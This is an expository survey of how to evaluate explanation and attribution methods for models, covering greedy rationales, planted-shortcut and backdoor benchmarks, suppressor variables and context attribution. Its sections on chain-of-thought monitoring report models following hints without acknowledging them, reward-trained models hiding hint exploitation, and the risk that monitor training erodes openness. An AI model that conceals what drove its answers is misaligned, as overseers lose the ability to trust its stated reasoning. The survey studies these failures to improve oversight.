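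Trying every subset of words is infeasible, so the paper's method, greedy rationalization, starts with no words and repeatedly adds whichever word most raises the probability of the prediction. It stops when the prediction becomes the model's top choice. In the paper's example, the model has predicted "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". The probability of "bark" would be 0.04 after adding "The", 0.13 after adding "hungry" and 0.41 after adding "loud", so the method adds "loud".

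The search feeds the model fragments of text, which can produce strange results. When GPT-2 was given only the word "the", in a position other than the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. Vafa and colleagues fixed this by training the model further on text with randomly missing words. As with Hase and colleagues' similar training, the explanation then describes the adjusted model rather than the original.

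They compared the method with six others, each of which added words in its own order until the model made the same prediction. One test used prompts such as a story about landing in Japan and staying in the capital, interrupted by an irrelevant sentence about a dream. A good rationale for "Tokyo" should contain "Japan" and nothing from the dream. Almost every rationale contained the important word, but the rationales differed in how many other words they included.

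The other test used human annotations of 107 story passages. One person ranked the words in a passage by how much they helped to predict its last word, and another saw them in that order until they guessed the last word. The words shown by then became the reference.

| Method | Words needed, Japan-type prompts | Rationales free of the distractor | Words needed, stories | Token F1 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
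| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% | 17.9 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 6% | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 62.8 | 0.21 |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 12% | 73.9 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times input | 38.0 | 1% | 68.3 | 0.21 |

Greedy rationalization scores best in every column, but the comparison favours it because it searches directly for a short set of words that passes the stopping rule. When each method had chosen five words, attention averaged over all layers agreed with people's choices better than the greedy method did, so the greedy method's higher final F1 probably comes from stopping sooner. More than half of the greedy method's rationales on the Japan-type prompts still included irrelevant words.

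### Written reasons and the hint test

Modern language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than a list of highlighted words. Overseers would like to treat it as a record of why the model answered as it did.

The usual check is to insert a hint. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an addition such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) counts the model as relying on the hint only if the answer changes and the new answer is the hinted one:

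Y = 1 if ŷ₁ ≠ ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ = y_hint, otherwise Y = 0

Here ŷ₀ is the answer without the hint and ŷ₁ is the answer with it. For the cases where Y = 1, the tester checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which it does.

Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 by adding cues to reasoning questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers but did not appear in their stated reasoning (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

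Those models had not learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that had. They put six types of hint in questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a user's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and information the model was not supposed to have. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it. In a separate experiment, models trained through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

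Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same hint types. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size.

However, the measured rate depends heavily on which classifier judges whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The acknowledgment rate was 74.4% with a search for set phrases, 82.6% with the same search backed up by three language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1, which had a rate of 39% in Anthropic's study, scored 94.8% with the combined system and 74.8% with Sonnet. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one of these two classifiers and seventh under the other.

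The gap was largest for hints that gave a user's opinion, where the combined system reported 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. The combined system mostly accepted any mention of the hint, while Sonnet required the reasoning to treat it as a reason for the answer. The looser standard is still useful to an overseer, because a chain of thought that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore the suggestion is misleading but shows the overseer where to look.

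### Hints that are hard to use

Newer models can still follow simple hints without mentioning them in their rationales. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested 11 models on questions they could usually answer correctly, adding hints that pointed to wrong answers. GPT-5.5 followed a simple hint without disclosing it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was only 3 points.

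Other hints required some work. One was to number the letters from A = 0 and choose the letter (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. Undisclosed use of these hints was at most 5 points above the baseline, and models that followed them usually wrote out the calculation. This supports an earlier finding by Emmons and colleagues on Gemini models that when a model needs its chain of thought to do the work, it has to write that work where an overseer can read it.

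Dhoot and Hao admit that the experiment can't tell whether the models were unable to use the harder hints silently or just less inclined to follow them. In a further experiment, models rarely hid their use of hints, even when they could decode them without writing anything down. Dhoot and Hao warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. Difficulty therefore makes hidden reliance less likely, but an overseer can't assume that none occurs.

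### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test misclassifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. In their experiments on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the hint test classified at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful.

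Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k hint-following responses would mention the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. It barely rose with k for hints in metadata or for black squares beside the suggested answer. They interpret a rise with k as a sign of incompleteness, arguing that genuine unfaithfulness would keep the chance flat.

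That inference is weak. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Any model that sometimes mentions the hint will produce a curve that rises with the number of responses, but an overseer who reads only one response would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the hint, attached it to the question without the hint, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer:

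indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the plain question, c the ordinary reasoning and c_h the reasoning written under the hint. With the professor hint, the effect was clearly different from zero for every model and task, even when the reasoning did not mention the hint. So the reasoning text partly determined the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already reached. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* similarly suggests that a hint nudges the reasoning as the model produces it, and that mentioning the hint would serve no purpose.

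This means the chain of thought can still count as part of the model's computation, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If the hint were an applicant's sex, its unstated influence on the reasoning would be just as unacceptable, and an overseer could not detect it by reading the text.

### Credit for reasons and credit for explanations

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a system should get credit only for what the evidence shows it can do. The paper is about language models that explain human decisions. For example, a model might predict which gamble a person will choose and give the person's dislike of losses as the reason. The model gets credit for prediction if the prediction is correct, and for generating reasons if the reason is sensible. It gets credit for explaining the decision only if there is evidence that the stated reason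 tracks what produced the choice.

Wang's test is whether a weaker system could have done equally well. One program could predict the choice from statistical patterns, and another could then write a plausible story about it. If this pair would get the same marks, the marks don't measure explanation. To distinguish an explanation from a plausible story, a researcher could change what counts as a loss in the gamble and see whether people's choices change as the stated reason implies.

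The argument also applies to a model's account of its own answers, although Wang treats the two as separate problems. Plausible reasons show that the model can write them, and the hint tests show that such reasons can leave out something that changed the answer.

One could object that people are no better at explaining their own choices. In an experiment that Wang cites, researchers secretly swapped what participants had chosen, and many participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had never made. Wang answers that psychologists therefore treat such explanations as data to check.

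The strongest reply is that some written reasons pass a proper check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's responses to related inputs. The observer sees an answer with or without its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the explanation improves the predictions, it contains real information about the model. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses written reasons altogether, but it does more to meet Wang's standard than to refute it, because Wang also asks for evidence from changed conditions.

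Whether an explanation looks faithful also depends on which related inputs the observer sees. Suppose a classifier usually relies on praise but calls any review that mentions Netflix positive. The explanation "the reviewer praised the acting" would help the observer predict the classifier's output on most reviews, so it would look faithful unless the test included reviews with "Netflix" added or removed.

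*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks the model itself to edit the text so that its prediction flips. Suppose the invented classifier could write. If it replaced "beautiful" with a neutral word, the probability would fall only to 0.85 and the explanation would fail. If it deleted "Netflix", the probability would fall to 0.45 and the explanation would pass. The study compares the edited words with human highlights separately, so a strange but accurate explanation can still count as faithful.

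Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, argue that hint tests are too narrow because the tester knows the cause in advance. They look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real prompts and use edits to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a small computer function as returning 2 to 9, when it returned 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. A person asked to mark the evidence in the code would probably have marked the arithmetic rather than the parameter names.

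### Using a model's rationale as the reference

If the selected words don't show how the model reached its decision, a benchmark that treats them as the correct answer can give accurate attribution methods low scores. In the punctuation example, the selection for the positive review is "clever" and the full stop. An attribution method that correctly attributes the predictor's decision entirely to the full stop has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.5, for a token F1 of 0.67. A method that also highlights "clever" gets 1.0. If the selector had chosen the label because of a word outside the selection, a method that attributed the decision to that word alone would score 0.

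Greedy rationales avoid the trained selector, but each may be just one of several sets of words sufficient for the prediction. If "superb" and "brilliant" are each enough, the search may return "superb", and a method that picks "brilliant" gets no credit.

Another problem with written reasons is that someone must match their sentences to words in the input. Even with perfect matching, a reference built from these reasons would omit some inputs that changed the answer. In Young's data, the hint changed the answer in all 10,276 cases, but by Sonnet's standard the reasoning did not acknowledge it as a reason in about 3,100. In those cases, an attribution method that correctly ranked the hint first would score lower than one that reproduced the model's stated reasons.

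Karvonen and colleagues' system writes an explanation for each behaviour it investigates. The explanation is often compelling, but they don't use it as the correct answer because it may be partly wrong or miss important causes. They base their labels on whether each edit changed the behaviour. An overseer can still use written reasons to help decide what to edit, and a feature that changes the answer but doesn't appear in the stated reasons is worth investigating further.

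## Planted features whose importance is known by construction

In a benchmark built on planted features, researchers choose the cause of a behaviour before they train the model. Karvonen and colleagues instead start from a strange behaviour and search for its cause. The hint tests on written reasoning also use a cause chosen in advance, but researchers put it in the prompt instead of the training data.

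### A protocol for text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step protocol in 2021.

1. Choose a type of shortcut that an attribution method should be able to find, and decide how to write it into a text.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut, set each label to match it, and add these examples to the dataset. Also build a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
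3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Score the words of each test example with every attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

They tested three types of shortcut, built from made-up tokens such as #0 and #1. In the single-token type, #0 indicates label 0 and #1 indicates label 1. In the token-in-context type, they do so only if a third special token is also in the text. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens appear and the first one gives the label. The last two types imitate a natural shortcut in film reviews, where BERT classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little alone, and word order matters.

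The added examples made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues wanted enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut without getting worse at ordinary texts, but they did not tune the percentage. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that #0 alone would not predict the label.

In the step 4 check, models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut test examples right, and models trained on the original data got 50%. A model trained on film reviews without the shortcut can therefore only guess, so nothing else in those texts predicts the label. Sarpong and Commey point out that human highlights can't provide this kind of evidence about a model.

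The check is weaker for the token-in-context shortcut. Every shortcut test example contains the third token, so a model that ignored it and looked only for #0 or #1 would also score 100%. The ordinary examples with lone tokens make the model less likely to learn this simpler rule, but perfect accuracy doesn't rule it out.

### Which methods found the planted tokens

The main measure is precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens:

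precision at k = |top k words ∩ planted words| / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted words. If "Netflix" had been the planted word in the invented review, k would be 1. Method B, which ranks "Netflix" first, would score 1, and Method A, which ranks "beautiful" or "moving" first, would score 0. Against human highlights, A had a perfect score and B scored half as much.

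The table gives precision on SST-2, whose texts average 20 tokens. Scoring tokens at random would give a precision of roughly 0.05 with one planted token and 0.1 with two. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
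| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

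The top two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A gradient gives each word a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its vector, which must be reduced to a single score. Taking the length of the list worked almost perfectly on BERT, but taking the mean did not, presumably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues note that another team had used means and found the planted token in SST-2 only 12 to 13% of the time, a result that reflects the averaging more than the gradients.

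Integrated Gradients was just as sensitive to its settings. For BERT and the ordered pair, its precision was 0.71 with a mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with a padding token, which fills unused space. LIME's precision depended on the number of samples, especially on long texts. For BERT and the ordered pair on IMDb reviews, it rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.71 with 3,000.

The ranking of methods also changes with the model. Gradient length is the best choice for BERT and a poor one for the LSTM whenever the shortcut has two tokens. A precision of 0.5 on these two-token tests usually means that the method ranked one planted token at the top and the other far down. On a dataset of toxic comments, a reader needed an average of 26 words to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut. A method that passes an easy test may also fail a slightly harder one. Gradient times input was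 perfect for the LSTM on every single-token test, but its precision fell to 0.35 on IMDb with the token-in-context shortcut.

These results disagree with the earlier references. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than gradients on most of ERASER's datasets, and Integrated Gradients agreed best with Chiang and Lee's removal marks, yet for BERT both were usually worse than gradient length at finding planted tokens. Some of the disagreement probably comes from settings, since "gradients" can mean either of the top two rows. Gradient length also ranked "eastwood" first in the sentence from the opening section, which gives some reason to believe that the classifier relied on the name. This evidence is modest because a real name differs from a made-up token and Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once.

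### Leaving the model no alternative

Planting a predictive feature doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Adebayo and colleagues' dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the animal. A model trained on it could do well using the background, the animal or both, so a method that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong.

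To solve this, they first flip each original label with probability 1 − r. With r = 0.5, the new label is random, and nothing in the original image predicts it. They then insert a feature according to the new label, such as a watermark on every image whose new label is positive. A model that doesn't use the inserted feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). It could exceed that limit by luck, but with r = 0.5 and 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

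Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of birds, using five kinds of change: blur, brightness, hue, noise and a watermark. They trained 100 image networks, of which 70 had a test accuracy above 95%. For those 70, they measured the share of attribution that fell in the region where the change could occur:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

The region has to include places where the feature is missing, because a network can call an image negative for lacking a watermark.

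The share of attribution inside the planted regions should be close to 100%. SHAP did best, with 69%, but the regions covered 40% of the image on average, so scores spread evenly over the image would get 40%. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence mattered. Zhou and colleagues also followed the networks during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the planted feature, but attribution to it rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks.

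The text version used beer reviews with labels assigned at random. Every article ("a", "an" or "the") became "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones, and a classifier with an attention layer learned to tell the two apart with over 97% accuracy. Nobody would mark "the" as evidence of a good beer, so human highlights would be useless here. The attention weights barely favoured articles, which made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. The layer beneath had already mixed information between neighbouring words, so weight on "beer" may partly reflect the "the" before it, but that doesn't help an overseer who sees only "beer" highlighted.

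Systems with a selector and a predictor did much better, picking almost only articles. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. One of the two systems then often picked irrelevant articles from the other half and missed relevant ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to inspect a real model. The developer trains a similar model that has to use a known feature and checks whether the method finds it. This advice is still useful, but the rankings in both studies are not a sound guide to current language models. The studies tested BERT, LSTMs and small image networks, which are now outdated, and the best method changed even between BERT and an LSTM.

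### Rarer shortcuts and larger models

Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts were also extreme, since they appeared in about a sixth of the training data and always matched the correct label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted weaker shortcuts in film reviews used to train the language model GPT-2. They arbitrarily chose one actor as "good" and another as "bad", and added each name to a few reviews with the matching sentiment.

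A shortcut linking actors to sentiment changed the model's predictions even though it appeared in only about 72 of nearly 25,000 reviews. Replacing the original actor with the "bad" one in positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "good" actor in negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review whose actor conflicted with its sentiment. A shortcut that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and was right only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

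To test attribution methods, Eshuijs and colleagues scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "bad" actor and once with a random name. A good method should give the planted name clearly higher scores than the random one. LIME did this better than Integrated Gradients. The team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), separated the names about as reliably as LIME and by a wider margin, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing the answer. HTA finds the attention heads (the parts of a network that move information between words) whose output favours one label, then traces that output back to the words it came from. It needs one run of the model, while LIME needs 3,000.

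HTA had an advantage in this test because Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processed the same planted names. They also warn that HTA could highlight a full stop if the model had gathered the meaning of a sentence there. The test compares a planted name only with other names, but an overseer who doesn't already suspect names needs it to stand out from every other word in the review.

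*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) moves the planted feature into the prompt. Each prompt contains worked examples and then a question. Most of the examples fit two rules. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" whether the rule is to add two letters or to double the number. A single example, "vvv" to "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so the correct answer for "i" is "iii". An attribution method passes if it gives that example the highest score, or one of the two highest, since the model needs a second example for comparison. The study used six language models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

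With only two candidate rules, a model that ignored the decisive example would still be right about half the time. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task first and left out the questions the models got wrong. Erasing one example at a time worked best. They call this somewhat obvious, because the task can't be solved without the decisive example. Among the methods that need less computation, gradient size frequently beat Integrated Gradients and attention. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models, but asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on them. No method was reliable on every task, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value stated earlier in the prompt.

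Two studies from 2026 check reliance more closely than a single accuracy figure can. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) plants shortcuts in the images given to classifiers that take both an image and a text, and scores its attribution method only on inputs where the classifier demonstrably followed the shortcut. The method flags inputs with an unusual balance between image, text and their interaction. It flagged every input where the classifier followed the shortcut and none of the shortcut-free inputs in the test. The flag doesn't identify what in the image was responsible, so an overseer would still have to find that.

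*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether attribution follows an expected trend, instead of whether it finds a known location. It trains image classifiers with the shortcut in four different proportions of the data and measures attribution to proper concepts in the image. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and attribution to the proper concepts should fall too. For one version of a method that fits a simple model to named concepts, the two moved in opposite directions on photographs of faces, with a correlation of −0.84. Its scores for proper concepts were highest when the shortcut was in 100% of the data and accuracy on clean images had collapsed, so its explanations would have reassured an overseer most about the classifier that performed worst on clean images.

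### Backdoors as a test

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained model works normally unless an image contains the trigger. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors as the reference for a benchmark called BackX. The researchers have each image both with and without the trigger, so they know exactly which pixels turned the right answer into the wrong one.

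BackX takes the image with the trigger, x̃, and replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest with the same pixels from the clean image, x:

x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

S is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. If the method found the trigger, the model should return to its original answer. This resembles a deletion test, but the replacement pixels come from the same photograph, so the result looks much more like an ordinary image than a picture with grey holes does. BackX also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among those the method ranked highest.

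Yang and colleagues compared nine methods on three image datasets. Methods that score individual pixels, using either plain gradients or gradients integrated along a path, generally beat the Grad-CAM family, whose maps are coarser. Settings also affected the results. Plain gradients did better when the score ignored their sign, and integrated gradients did better when they explained the network's raw output instead of its probabilities.

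More visible triggers were no easier to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious pattern without changing its weights much. Zhou and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from visibility, except for SHAP on watermarks. An overseer therefore can't assume that an attribution method will catch even obvious triggers.

Yang and colleagues also rate BackX against other benchmarks on four criteria: whether it leaves the model unchanged, keeps the inputs ordinary, has a checkable answer and is sensitive to small changes in the scores. BackX gets 3.5 out of 4, and the others get between 2 and 3. Its high score is unsurprising because Yang and colleagues wrote the criteria, but their criticisms of the other benchmarks are reasonable. For example, they fault an earlier backdoor benchmark by Lin and colleagues because it could not guarantee that the trigger alone had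 changed the prediction. A limitation of BackX is that it leaves out LIME and SHAP, partly because they require a lot of computation.

### A rival definition of importance

All these benchmarks call a feature important if the model uses it. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue for a different requirement. If a method scores a feature xⱼ as important, xⱼ should have a statistical association with the target y, which is the quantity the model is trying to predict:

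xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

They call this the statistical association property. Researchers can build a benchmark on it by generating data in which they choose which features are related to the target. This ground truth is also known by construction, but it describes the data rather than the model.

For a planted shortcut the two definitions usually agree, because "Netflix" both predicts the label and affects the classifier's output. They come apart for a suppressor variable, which improves a prediction without being related to the target. Suppose s and n are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and

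y = s

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

The first feature contains the signal with noise on top, and the second contains only the noise. The best model subtracts one from the other:

f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s + n − n = s

The model's squared error is 0. The feature x₂ is independent of y, so it is useless for predicting y on its own. But if a tester sets x₂ to its mean of 0, the model returns s + n, and the expected squared error rises to the variance of n, which is 1.

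| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with y | 1 | 0 |
| Weight in the model | 1 | −1 |
| Squared error after setting the feature to its mean | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error after removing the feature and refitting a linear model | 1 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

x₂ is important by the middle three measures but not at all by the first and last. The fourth row is a small version of ROAR, so x₂ still counts as important with retraining. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version of this case. Gradients, deletion and shuffling a feature's values all assign importance to the suppressor, while Pattern, a method that uses the covariance in the last row, assigns it none.

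*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a benchmark of 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal affects the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor affects the upper left and upper right. A classifier can use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left, but the benchmark counts any attribution to the upper right as a mistake. When the signal was strong, Pattern and related methods came close to a perfect score. LIME stayed near 0.6 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5, and SHAP was in between. But the classifiers were linear, and their weights showed that they used the upper right corner, so LIME lost points for attributions that were true of the model.

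### Reliance and association answer different questions

A medical example shows why the disagreement matters. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal level is 10 for women and 12 for men, and that the disease adds 2. A reading of 12 could then come from a sick woman or a healthy man, and a model can reliably classify both only if it also receives the patient's sex.

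A doctor who took a high attribution score for sex to mean that sex is a risk factor for the disease would be wrong, and the same mistake would mislead a researcher looking for causes or treatments. Haufe and colleagues are right to require an association for questions about the world, and they add that this is only a minimum requirement. An association doesn't show that a feature causes the disease or that changing it would help.

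An overseer who wants to know what the model relies on needs the other answer. Changing "woman" to "man" on a form with a reading of 12 changes the diagnosis from sick to healthy. The model therefore relies on that field by the ordinary definition, and a method that scored the field at zero would hide this. The overseer might then miss that a clerk's error in the field could reverse a diagnosis, or that the model will fail at a hospital where the normal levels differ.

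Haufe and colleagues rightly reply that, in a case equivalent to x₁ − x₂, changing the noise itself would not affect the model's output, because the noise enters both features and cancels out. They therefore doubt that "using a feature" is a clear notion. A hiring model with a weight on sex may exploit it, or may subtract its effect from another feature so that the output is independent of sex. An overseer who rejected every model with a weight on sex could reject the fairer model.

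But this justifies asking a second question after finding the reliance, not suppressing the finding. Whether a form field affects the output depends on which change the overseer has in mind. Editing the field alone changes the diagnosis, while a real difference in sex would also change the marker. Both facts are useful to an overseer, who has no reason to investigate how the model uses sex without first learning that it does.

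The association requirement also has trouble with features that matter only in combination. In the ordered-pair shortcut, #0 and #1 each appear in examples with either label, so neither token's presence is associated with the label. Taken literally, the requirement would forbid a method from highlighting either token, although together they determine the label.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) run into this problem with an example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. They call x₃ a suppressor with no predictive signal of its own. That is correct, but x₁ and x₂ have no predictive signal individually either, and they count those as important.

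Their method, PatternLocal, extends Pattern to nonlinear models. It starts from a local approximation such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the approximation's output across nearby training examples. They use the model's output instead of the true label because, they say, the label would explain the task and not the model. PatternLocal gives x₃ a score of zero in their example and beat other methods on two benchmarks with known suppressors. It requires representative training data, which an outside overseer may not have. It also removes suppressors, which an overseer would want to see when asking which features the model relies on.

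### How far planted features resemble natural ones

Natural shortcuts are messier than planted ones. They overlap with proper evidence, and a model may use both. Zhou and colleagues' method shows how quickly the certainty disappears. With r = 0.5, the planted feature should get all the credit. With r = 0.8, the original picture predicts the label up to 80% of the time, and there is no longer one correct score. They fall back on Shapley values, which average the accuracy gained by adding the planted feature first and by adding it second. For a perfect classifier, the planted feature then gets at least

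½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35

of a total gain of 0.5, or 70% of the credit. That is a reasonable convention, but it is a choice about how to share credit and not a fact that someone built into the data. So the reference is most certain in the case that resembles real data least.

The other objection is that researchers plant features they can already imagine. This limits what a good result means, though the test is still fair because nobody tells the attribution method which feature to find. A perfect score on planted words is no evidence about how a method handles more abstract shortcuts, such as a grammatical pattern or the overlap between two sentences. Bastings and colleagues, who planted words, doubt that highlights would help anyone notice such shortcuts.

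A failure is more informative than a success. If a method can't find a token that decides every label, there is little reason to trust it with something subtler in the same kind of model. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that synthetic benchmarks in general can expose a bad method through a counterexample but can only partly validate a good one. A failure on one kind of model doesn't always carry over to another, though, since gradient times input failed on BERT but did well on the LSTM.

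Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features. Researchers can also test methods on shortcuts that people have discovered in real data. Eshuijs and colleagues did a little of this with ratings written inside film reviews, and HTA detected "4/10" better than LIME and Integrated Gradients did. Researchers can confirm that a model relies on such a rating by changing it and running the model again. But few such shortcuts are known. To catch the ones nobody has noticed, an overseer needs a test that doesn't start from a list of suspected features, such as deleting the evidence that people marked and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

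## Support for an answer versus cause of an answer

When a language model is given documents in its context along with a question, context attribution scores pieces of those documents, usually sentences, for how much each contributed to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task under that name. A sentence can support an answer without having affected it, because the model may have already learned the answer in training. This problem hardly matters for film reviews.

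In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support the answer, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to give it. The usual test for corroborative attribution is whether a person would accept the sentence "According to this source, [answer]."

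Suppose the context includes a museum's brochure and the model answers that the museum opened in 1987.

| How the model got 1987 | Sentence in the brochure | Supports the answer | Caused the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the date in the brochure | "The museum opened in 1987" | yes | yes |
| It remembered the date from training | "The museum opened in 1987" | yes | no |
| It misread the brochure | "The new wing opened in 1987" | no | yes |

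Cohen-Wang and colleagues look for what caused the answer. If the model misread the brochure, a search for support might find nothing, but a search for causes should find the sentence about the new wing, which would help someone correct the mistake. If the model remembered the date, they want the method to attribute the answer to no part of the context.

Some uses need both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts legal documents. A lawyer needs sources showing that the draft follows local law, and may also need to know which earlier documents the model borrowed from.

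Models' acknowledgements can confuse support for an answer with its cause. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models credit a user's suggestion when, and only when, it affected the answer. GPT-5 mini credited the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had affected the answer and in 65% of those where it hadn't. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. A user can already see whether an answer agrees with the suggestion, and GPT-5 mini's acknowledgements add almost no information about whether the suggestion affected the answer.

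### Finding causes in a long context

ContextCite works much like LIME, but removes whole sentences, each with a probability of one half. It fits its linear model to p, the probability that the language model would still write the same response:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a handful of sentences matter to any one statement. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

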